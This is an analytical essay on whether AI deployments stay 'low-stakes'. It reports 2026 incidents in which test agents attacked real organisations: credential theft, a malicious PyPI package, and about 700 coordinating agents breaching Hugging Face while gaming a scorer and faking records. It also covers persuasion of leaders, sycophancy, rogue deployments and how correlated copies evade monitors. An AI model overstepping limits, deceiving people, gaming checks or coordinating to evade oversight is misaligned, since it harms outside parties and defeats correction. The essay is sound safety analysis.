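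The reviewer could instead score an action by the worst that the AI could do afterwards before anyone corrected it. That would catch enabling actions, but it would also make many harmless ones look dangerous, since almost any file edit could be a first step toward harm. It seems sensible to use this stricter test only for actions that touch logs, training data, access permissions or the model's own weights.

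### Three breaches that began as tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of those runs, affecting three organisations.

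All the runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In four runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason.
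- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. The package was online for roughly an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude obtained and used to get further into its infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and ended the attack on its own.

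Much of this was reversible. PyPI's automatic security removed the package, and the organisations could replace their credentials and close the security gaps. They could not undo the copying of confidential information, though the harm from that depends on who ends up with the copies. When Anthropic published its account, it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations, so that organisation had not yet knowingly begun repairs.

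The incidents also fell far short of catastrophe. Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the largest known data exposure was several hundred rows. Anthropic found no case in which a model copied itself out, deliberately tried to escape or pursued a goal of its own. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own models, and at the time it was still discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

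The package is the most instructive of the three for the low-stakes condition. Publishing it once led to code running on 15 machines within an hour, and Claude ended up attacking a security company it had never heard of. When an agent releases something to the public, the harm depends on who uses it, so the developer cannot firmly limit the harm in advance. The same package under a more popular name might have run on thousands of machines before PyPI removed it.

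Claude also had to take many steps before it could publish. It needed an account, which required an email address, and to get that it first tried to get a phone number and the money to pay for one. Someone watching the run live could have stopped it at any of these points, and Anthropic lists live monitoring among the measures that might have prevented the incidents. So even when a single action does the damage, many earlier actions may warn of it. The deletion at PocketOS, which reportedly took nine seconds, gave much less warning.

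Anthropic says that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked this behaviour. The tests ran without those safeguards to measure what the models could do. The incidents are therefore poor evidence about ordinary customers' use of Claude, but the testing was still a use of AI that affected real companies. Buhl and colleagues' argument for a low-stakes research agent depends on a datacentre with no outside connection. Anthropic wrongly believed for months that it had a sealed environment of roughly this kind, which shows that even a careful developer can be mistaken about whether an AI is cut off from the outside world.

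### Nineteen actions on the live internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. To measure the agents' full abilities, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

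Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, went out of bounds. The 19 actions were far from independent, since most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent's editing resembles an enabling action on a very small scale, because it would have made the attack harder to notice if it had worked.

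AISI and the code-hosting platform GitHub removed most of what the agents left behind and notified the users whom the agents had contacted. Nobody can unsend the messages that reached real people, but AISI wrote in its technical report that "to the best of our knowledge" no harm resulted (quoted in Willison, 2026).

It is difficult to judge how close this came to serious damage. The attempts failed, and AISI says that no agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack the institute's systems. But AISI also describes the margin in several cases as narrow, because it relied on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A tired maintainer might have approved the code. The consequences would then have depended on how many people installed the project, which had no fixed limit, as with Claude's package.

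The conditions were unusual, and mistakes in some instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its permitted scope. But in some runs the agent overstepped even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly, so the mistakes do not fully explain its behavior. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

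An error rate from one environment is weak evidence about the rate in another, particularly for the rare actions that matter most here. AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122 is roughly two thousand times Anthropic's six in 141,006. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins while AISI also counted attempts, and AISI's agents had open internet access and a task that encouraged them to use it. Still, a developer who had seen only Anthropic's figure would have badly underestimated what Mythos 5 did in AISI's exercise.

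### How close are current agents to an enabling action?

*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the attack by OpenAI's models, repeats Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves and a true rogue, which has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. The Claude models in Anthropic's tests only misbehaved. They reached machines they should not have touched, but they did not move themselves there or stop Anthropic from shutting them down. The agent in AISI's exercise tried to hide its actions from people outside, but AISI could still end the run.

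METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start what METR calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

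METR acknowledges that companies could silently withdraw from the exercise and redact non-public information, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. This probably makes the public account somewhat more favorable to the companies, though METR stands by its conclusions.

If METR is right, the agents of early 2026 could perhaps have taken the easy first step in Shlegeris's story but would have struggled with the month that follows. If the staff can find and shut down a small rogue deployment, k stays finite and the damage may be quite limited, but k does not stay finite if they can't find it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months, in terms of plausible robustness, so a developer who relies on being able to stop them would have to test that ability again with each new generation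 of models.

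## Can one conversation with an influential person be catastrophic?

An AI that can only talk may be answering someone who can close a border, order an air strike or release a new AI model. The AI itself seems to have about as little power as a deployed system can have. It cannot delete a database or publish a package, and in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the copy that only answers questions is the more restricted of the two. Railway could delay deletions by 48 hours because the agent's requests had to pass through Railway's own software before taking effect. The developer has no comparable step to delay when the effect depends on what a reader decides to do.

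The argument that one conversation could break the low-stakes condition has four premises:

1. Some people make decisions with very large stakes.
2. Some of them consult AI, directly or through their staff.
3. An AI's answer can change such a decision.
4. The person may carry out the decision before anyone corrects the answer.

All four conditions have to hold in the same conversation, which is a much stronger requirement than each holding in some conversation. But the third is easier to meet than it sounds, because the answer only has to change the probability of a wrong decision. Suppose a wrong decision would destroy a tenth of V, the total value at stake, and one bad answer raises its probability from 10 to 12 percent. The expected loss is 0.002V, so the stake bound ρ is at least that large. Over a million decisions, Christiano's guarantee then gives no useful bound. Because ρ is a maximum,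 one such user is enough to make it this large, even if all the chatbot's other conversations are low-stakes.

ρ is calculated assuming good behaviour after the bad answer, so it includes only the loss that would remain if the leader could ask again and get a good answer. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise.

### Who consults AI, and about what

The first premise is clearly true of a few people. A president of the United States can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. Most leaders share their authority with cabinets, parliaments and courts, which lowers the stakes of anything they decide alone.

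Some leaders consult chatbots. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. His spokesman said he did not enter security-sensitive information. Earlier that year New Scientist obtained some of the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Neither disclosure shows that an answer changed a decision, and Kyle's questions were low-stakes.

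Advice can also reach a leader through staff who use AI. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic expected major governments to use the model substantially, but acknowledged that it knew less about that use than about its own. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) describe AI models used inside government agencies and contractors that give the models access to classified information and to staff with security clearance. They argue that agencies should treat such models as possible insider threats, as they would an employee with the same access.

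A minister who has never used a chatbot may still rely on one through intelligence briefings. Jacob Klein, head of threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that individual government employees or contractors increasingly use AI to automate work that once took teams of analysts, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). His examples concern state surveillance, not advice to heads of government. But if one person with an AI replaces a team, fewer people read the raw material and could notice errors in a summary.

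Governments' promises about AI and nuclear weapons have mostly been about who decides to use the weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision. A month earlier Anthony Cotton, who then headed US Strategic Command, had said that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. Both statements allow AI to sort warnings or compare options. They do little about bad advice, because the human in control can still act on it.

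Much less is publicly known about what the heads of AI companies ask their own models. But their companies use the models heavily, and a decision to release or deploy a system could have larger effects than most ministers' decisions.

### How far a conversation moves people

The best evidence on the third premise comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four preregistered experiments (with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance) with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

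The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, also helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
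| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups who talked to human persuaders. Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

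The AI did no better than the coached debaters when it was held to roughly their length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the other side had lied.

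In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

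This fading is less reassuring when a single conversation can be decisive. The participants had already made the first donation by the time the effect faded. Likewise, a leader needs to stay persuaded only until he gives the order, and changing his mind months later won't undo an air strike.

### Why a prime minister is not a survey participant

Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants were volunteers talking to strangers, that a £1 donation is a small matter, and that experienced negotiators or politicians might be more persuasive than the people they tested. A leader is also more likely than the participants to know the issue well, have a public position to defend, and hear from skilled persuaders every working day. The AI's lead over humans was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), which is some evidence that knowledge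 helps a little.

Advisers probably protect a leader from a persuasive AI more than the leader's own knowledge does. If an official condenses the AI's 2,000 words into half a page, the leader never sees the many claims that gave the AI its advantage. An AI held to human pace was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, but governments have long experience with persuasive people. A leader who talks to a chatbot without advisers has less protection.

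The researchers also instructed their models to persuade, while Kristersson was asking for a second opinion. The experiments therefore measure how persuasive a model can be when instructed to persuade, not how often ordinary advice misleads. But someone who chooses to ask for advice may trust the answer more than a participant trusts a stranger arguing a case. I know of no way to convert 13 points on an opinion scale into a change in the probability that a head of government signs an order, and it would be a mistake to use the 48 percent to calculate ρ.

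### Flattery and omission

An answer can do harm without any attempt to persuade. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. A leader who is already leaning towards a bad decision will hear from a flattering chatbot that it is a good one. This can do harm if it removes the doubt that would have led her to ask someone else.

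Omissions are harder to detect than false statements. Suppose a minister asks an AI whether to close a port after reports of an infection, and the AI gives five true reasons for closing it but doesn't mention that the port handles most of the country's insulin. A fact-checker would find no errors in the answer. An AI can mislead by omission more easily when giving advice than when writing code, because code has to run.

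Anthropic has found mild slants of this sort in its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a version of Claude with reduced refusals, used mainly for testing. This version showed a small increase in self-serving bias, for instance when recommending AI systems to users, which led to somewhat misleading statements. Anthropic also reports anecdotal evidence that its models tend to be more positive about Anthropic and its leaders than about rival developers. Neither finding is alarming when a user is choosing software, but if an official were drafting rules for AI companies, the second would be a conflict of interest that a human adviser would have to declare.

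### How long before someone objects

Most large decisions are slow. A new law or a defence budget takes months, and many people with different interests read the drafts. If Kristersson had taken a bad idea from ChatGPT, he would still have needed the support of his cabinet and, for any new law, a majority in parliament. Any of these people could catch the mistake, so the fourth premise usually fails for decisions of this kind.

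That protection weakens if the others consult the same model. A minister, her adviser and the official who checks their figures may all get the same mistaken answer from one chatbot, and their agreement will look like three independent opinions.

In a nuclear crisis, leaders may have only minutes to decide what to do. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. One sceptical person was enough to stop the error even with very little time, but only because the Soviet system put a human between the computer and the commanders. An AI that summarised the warnings directly for the commanders would have removed that human check.

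Retraining cannot help in either case. OpenAI needed days to withdraw an update that made its model flatter users, even with many users complaining in public. A leader's conversation may be confidential, so the developer may never learn that the advice was bad. Correcting the advice in time depends on another person who knows enough to object and has the standing to be heard.

### The researcher who can grant access

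The influential person could be a researcher rather than a head of government. In Habryka's example, an AI talks a researcher into giving it more resources. Even an employee with little power outside an AI company can greatly affect whether others can correct the AI if that employee can change its permissions. If the AI persuades the employee to let it alter its own logs, the conversation has led a human to carry out an enabling action.

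The second premise is easy to satisfy here, because such employees work with the models all day. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company was then using widely for its own work, notes that the model had no permission to manage access controls. To get more access, a model under that restriction would have to use some other route, such as asking a person. The request could sound ordinary. For example, the model could say that a job keeps failing and would finish if it could write to one more folder.

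Researchers at these companies are better informed than the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, and many are looking for this behaviour. The maintainer in AISI's exercise also resisted an agent's pressure. A company can also require a second person to approve any change to logs or permissions, and can revoke access if it notices in time.

However, monitoring may not cover the conversation. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's monitoring of internal use leaves out steps in which the model calls no tools, on the theory that they cannot be dangerous. An attempt to persuade an employee would be such a step.

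### Anthropic's case about governments

Anthropic has listed bad advice to governments as a danger since its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), under the name "decision sabotage within major governments". The February report describes a model that can shape the information and ideas reaching important decision-makers, and uses this opportunity to influence government actions in its own interests. Anthropic thinks governments account for a large majority of the risk that remains when use inside the leading AI companies is set aside.

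It rates this pathway as needing a high frequency of actions and moderate complexity. A model would have to decide what to show to whom across many interactions with leaders and their advisers, without becoming so obvious that somebody grew concerned. Anthropic then gives three reasons for thinking the risk small, and grades each one:

- **Lack of a consistent propensity (strong).** Anthropic does not believe that Claude Opus 4.6 has goals that would lead it to attempt this. It finds that largely sufficient, because the pathway needs frequent actions in many contexts.
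- **Restricted use (moderate).** Governments, and legislatures especially, adopt new technology cautiously, and AI models do not have a reputation for being highly reliable.
- **Monitoring (weak).** Anthropic sees much less of what happens at its customers than at its own offices, though it thinks operators would have a fairly good chance of noticing steps towards catastrophe.

The strongest of these reasons depends on the frequency rating. To mislead hundreds of officials, a model would need a consistent tendency to mislead, which tests have a reasonable chance of finding. It needs no such tendency if one conversation in a crisis is enough. Anthropic partly concedes this. It says it cannot fully rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an adversary has planted to appear only in certain circumstances. It also says its limited view of government use makes realistic testing harder. In the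 update on Mythos Preview, it describes rare misaligned actions that happen to occur where they can have a large effect, and calls such coincidences "rare, but possible".

One conversation could also be catastrophic because of an honest mistake. The February report included such mistakes in high-stakes situations as part of the threat, but an absence of bad goals does not prevent them. The April update on Mythos Preview leaves out honest mistakes. It also leaves out every pathway through outside customers, because the model was not generally available. Excluding mistakes makes sense in a study of misalignment, but it leaves a gap for the low-stakes condition, since a war that starts from a misread satellite image is just as bad as one that starts from a scheme.

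Anthropic's report of August 2026 restored the government pathway, now as "undermining decisions within major governments". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post that summarises the report, gives Anthropic's argument that customers use the models less, and more cautiously, than Anthropic does. Lower volume is a good reason to expect fewer slanted answers in total, but it is little evidence about the stakes of any one of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. That rating covers all the pathways together, so it doesn't show how Anthropic's view of the government pathway changed.

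### One answer or ten thousand

Suppose a model gives the same slanted answer to 10,000 officials, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of becoming suspicious enough to report it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 99.995 percent. This widespread slant involves thousands of bad actions, which the low-stakes condition allows for, and developers have time to retrain the model if someone reports it. A single slanted answer to one leader has a 99.9 percent chance of going unreported, and it leaves developers almost no evidence to find.

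The first figure is too optimistic if the officials tend to miss the same problems, as they might with a slant towards the developer's interests. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured reduces the risk, because the model's influence on an official who talks to it once will have mostly worn off by the time a slow decision is due. But they did not test whether the effect lasts when conversations are repeated, as they would be for officials who use a model every day.

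Anthropic lists evidence that would undermine its February assessment, including credible evidence that a major government that uses Claude relies on any language model heavily enough for the model to strongly influence high-stakes decisions. Such reliance is a reasonable warning sign for a slant spread over thousands of answers. It would not reveal the risk from a leader asking a chatbot one question during a crisis, because her government could rely on AI very little and still act on that answer.

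## Do many copies acting together still count as many actions?

A catastrophe that takes 50 bad actions gives developers 49 chances to notice that something is wrong, but only if the actions come at different times and from separate mistakes. A company may run thousands of copies of one model at once, and an error they all make together may give no more warning than a single action would.

If an agent that has gone wrong takes one bad action every ten minutes, it needs more than eight hours to take 50. Seven hundred agents that go wrong together take a total of 50 in about 43 seconds, and no company retrains a model in that time.

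Christiano's bound covers copies that err together, because it holds however the errors are clustered and measures the correction latency k in decisions. If each decision can do at most a millionth of V in damage and an agent makes 1,000 decisions before retraining, one agent can do at most 0.001V of damage. If the company runs 1,200 such agents on the same retraining schedule, k becomes 1.2 million and the limit becomes 1.2V, which is more than there is to lose. Running more copies can therefore remove a deployment's guarantee, even if the model and what each copy may do stay the same.

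### The same average with a different risk

Buhl and colleagues' argument about the critical number Z is more vulnerable to errors that share a cause, because it starts from an average error rate. The research agent discussed earlier takes 10,000 actions in a run, of which 10 are bad on average. If its errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more bad actions is below one in 10¹⁸. If all the errors share one cause, the agent might instead be flawless in 999 runs out of 1,000 and take 10,000 bad actions in the remaining run. The mean is still 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, but the chance of at least 50 bad actions is now one in 1,000.

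That chance is the same for every Z from 1 to 10,000. When Z is small, the correlation lowers the risk. An agent with independent errors would almost always take at least one bad action in a run, while this one does so in only 0.1 percent of runs. The correlation raises the risk once Z passes about 21, so the deployments it makes more dangerous are the ones that looked safe because harm took many actions.

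An all-or-nothing agent is an extreme case, but even a rare fault of the same kind makes a large number of bad actions far more likely. If errors stay independent except in one run out of a million, when a fault spoils every action, the mean number of bad actions rises from 10 to about 10.01. The chance of 50 or more rises to one in a million, at least a trillion times what it was.

Developers can't distinguish the all-or-nothing agent from the agent with independent errors by measuring the average error rate more carefully. If they check one random action from each of many runs, the results for the two agents will be statistically identical, because any single action has a 0.1 percent chance of being bad. If they check 3,000 actions from one run, they should find about three errors by the agent with independent errors and almost certainly none by the all-or-nothing agent, so the agent more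 likely to cause a disaster will look better.

It is more useful to ask how often a second action in a run is bad when the first one is. The answer is 0.1 percent for independent errors and 100 percent for the all-or-nothing agent. If r is the average correlation between pairs of actions, the variance of the number of bad actions among n is

nε(1 − ε)[1 + (n − 1)r].

For the research agent, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) is about 3 when r is zero, 32 when r is 0.01 and 316 when r is 1. But developers can estimate r only if the shared cause appears in their data, and tests will usually miss a fault that occurs in one run in a million.

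### How copies come to fail together

Copies with the same weights tend to react alike to the same input. If something in a company's shared code, such as a phrase an attacker planted, makes one agent misbehave, it may do the same to every agent that reads it. Anderson calls this environment-agent spread in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, and notes that many agents inside an AI company work in the same codebase.

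Instances can also spread bad behaviour through messages. For example, one might find a way to cheat and post it, and others might copy the method or take its use as permission to cheat.

Copies might even act together without a shared trigger or any messages, because each predicts that the others will decide as it does. Suppose that a hundred copies each control a small part of a system, and that sabotage works only if at least 50 take part. A copy that expected to act alone would have no reason to try, but it would have one if it predicted that the others, being the same model, would probably make the same choice. A monitor would find no message to intercept. The 2026 incidents include no clear example of this, though the other two mechanisms both operated in the largest incident.

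### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox, a sealed computing environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

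These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research produced it after six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work, but it supplied the data and could redact non-public information. OpenAI also published its own technical report in August.

The trouble began with tasks that the agents could not solve. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Stuck agents would search their surroundings for another way to pass. Every sandbox got its software packages from the same internal service, and agents discovered they could leave notes there for others to read.

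Late on 8 July one agent used the service to ask for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted messages. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the full report that the agents found a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They did not rely on it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, hundreds of agents worked for days because of a mistake they had all drawn from the same paper.

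The agents then organised a search for ways to fool this imaginary scorer. One agent with a large remaining budget took over an earlier agent's notes and sent out hundreds of assignments. The recipients divided up some of these and passed them on. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job and vetoing a plan. After some cases of mistaken identity, they began to sign messages cryptographically.

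On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next morning the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. METR counted 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined it.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets, gained the equivalent of administrator access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, most of the agents stopped abruptly, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

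METR and OpenAI both describe agents that attacked a real company in order to pass a test, but they differ on the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 expressed a wish to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and METR found it hard to tell them apart, so the two accounts may differ mostly in emphasis. METR also used an AI model to classify the motives and did not have time to check the results in detail.

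### What the isolation was worth

Buhl and colleagues' safety case requires runs that cannot affect one another. OpenAI believed its runs met this condition, but its sandboxes, though separate machines, were connected through a shared service. An argument that treats agents as independent therefore has to cover every service, file store and account they share.

On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service, and took it offline. The next day OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' earlier messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had set up a new board. OpenAI notes that its internal research model was in training during a period when an earlier board existed.

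The new board also let agents preserve work after a run ended. An agent running out of budget could leave its notes for a successor. When a sandbox reset, the agent's memory returned to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. The resets in Buhl and colleagues' design therefore work only if they clear everything that one run can write and another can read.

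Some of the correlation would have existed without any messages, because the agents faced the same kind of impossible task and held the same false belief about the scorer. METR also found that agents repeatedly had the same ideas independently. Two agents started message boards about five hours apart, the second unaware of the first, and two appear to have each invented personal mailboxes on their own. Agents often understood messages too terse for an outsider to follow, perhaps because the sender and the reader were instances of the same or similar models.

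Messages between the agents then added to the effect. About 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before an agent confirmed the way into Hugging Face's servers, and the share soon passed 90 percent afterward. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, but reasoned that its own task was impossible and that other agents were doing the same ("peers doing it").

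The 90 percent applies to agents that found the board, and Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never appeared there. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from this figure that nine out of ten copies of a model will join an attack once it starts.

The silence of those that did is more worrying. As with the officials who might each report slanted advice, if each of the 1,200 agents had even a 1 percent independent chance of telling a human, at least one would almost certainly have done so. METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so, and none went ahead. Some saw no way to reach anyone, and others thought it was not their task.

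### Whether the agents wanted anything in common

The attack doesn't show that copies of a model share a long-term plan. The agents shared an aim for a few days because they had the same kind of task, and they often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' own actions, but METR saw only small tests of this technique, which the agents meant to use against the automated scorer. METR found little reasoning about how to deceive people, though it could not rule out subtler deception. It did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

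Still, some agents put the group's aim ahead of their own. Several ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help others. OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training models to work together through an official tool. The habit spread to improvised channels, where it sometimes earned rewards. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat while the more serious kind rose sharply.

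The attack happened under unusual conditions. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in production can reduce the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. This lowers the average failure rate, but the remaining failures might still happen all at once rather than being spread out.

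Anderson thinks that failures like this are less dangerous than a group of schemers coordinating in secret, but that AI companies underestimate them. Evidence that a model has no consistent bad goal across situations does little to rule out a situation that makes many copies misbehave together. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 calls this possibility context-dependent misalignment. According to thezvi, Anthropic judges that undiscovered severe forms have low expected harm, but is less confident of this than it is that severe misalignment across a broad range of situations is very unlikely. thezvi agrees with the conclusion for now but finds the arguments for it weak, since they rest mostly on Anthropic's experience. Anderson considers Anthropic's assessment of present risk broadly reasonable, but expects many of its arguments to fail as models improve and train in groups.

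### Copies that fight, and copies that work alone

Having the same weights does not make agents cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment that the newsletter LobsterBlog describes. Three instances of one Claude model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew that the others existed. When their work collided, they treated the interference as hostile. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes. Some resorted to self-replicating malware, according to Anderson.

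This counts against the idea that copies naturally conspire, and rivals may get in each other's way. But it is still a correlated failure. Every model that Anthropic tested responded to the collision with hostility, so several agents took bad actions at once. A company could lose its code in such a fight, just as it could in a joint attack.

Anthropic reports that its accidental breaches of three organisations each involved a single instance of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with others. However, Anderson notes that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests in the same month, instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. Because the same model worked alone in one setting and with other agents in another, it is hard to treat correlation as a fixed property of a model.

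Results from controlled experiments are also mixed. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses, Claude formed illegal cartels, lied and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training it had added to improve Claude's business skills and resistance to hostile agents. It left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. This suggests that developers can correct collusion once they know about it.

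Anderson also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how bad ideas spread from agent to agent, and found that the danger is currently easy to reduce. Anderson suspects this may be partly because ideas that would really catch on are hard to simulate. An experimenter has to choose an idea to release, while the agents on OpenAI's board generated thousands and spread the ones that other agents found useful.

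Groups may not be much more capable than the same number of agents working separately. In tests by Anthropic, a coordinated group found about as many software vulnerabilities as individual agents that processed the same total amount of text. Anderson replies that a real attack gains more from coordination, because a group can take more actions before the defenders respond and can combine discoveries from different places. METR's evidence partly supports him. METR judged that the agents on the board reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone, though they never found a general way to fool the scorer.

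### Using models that fail differently

Anderson proposes that a group of agents should always be monitored by a different model, ideally from a different family. METR's investigation shows why. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, even though instances of Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second Sol agent to review the case, and the second agent suggested that the first may have exaggerated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

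Whether using a different model helps depends on its job. Suppose a company splits the 10,000 actions evenly between two models, and each model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that spoils all 5,000 of its actions. If Z is 50, either model can cause the disaster by itself, so the chance of disaster nearly doubles, to about 0.2 percent. Mixing models among the workers helps only when the disaster requires bad actions from both groups.

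Suppose instead that one model does all the work and another monitors it. If the monitor misses such a breakdown one time in ten, for reasons unrelated to the worker's fault, the chance of an unnoticed breakdown falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If the monitor is a copy of the worker and the same fault makes it miss the breakdown, the chance stays at one in 1,000. Models from different companies probably fall between these cases, because they learn from much of the same text and may share some weaknesses. A company would have to test for that overlap by checking how often the monitor fails on the actions that the worker gets wrong.

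## Can influence build up until it cannot be reversed?

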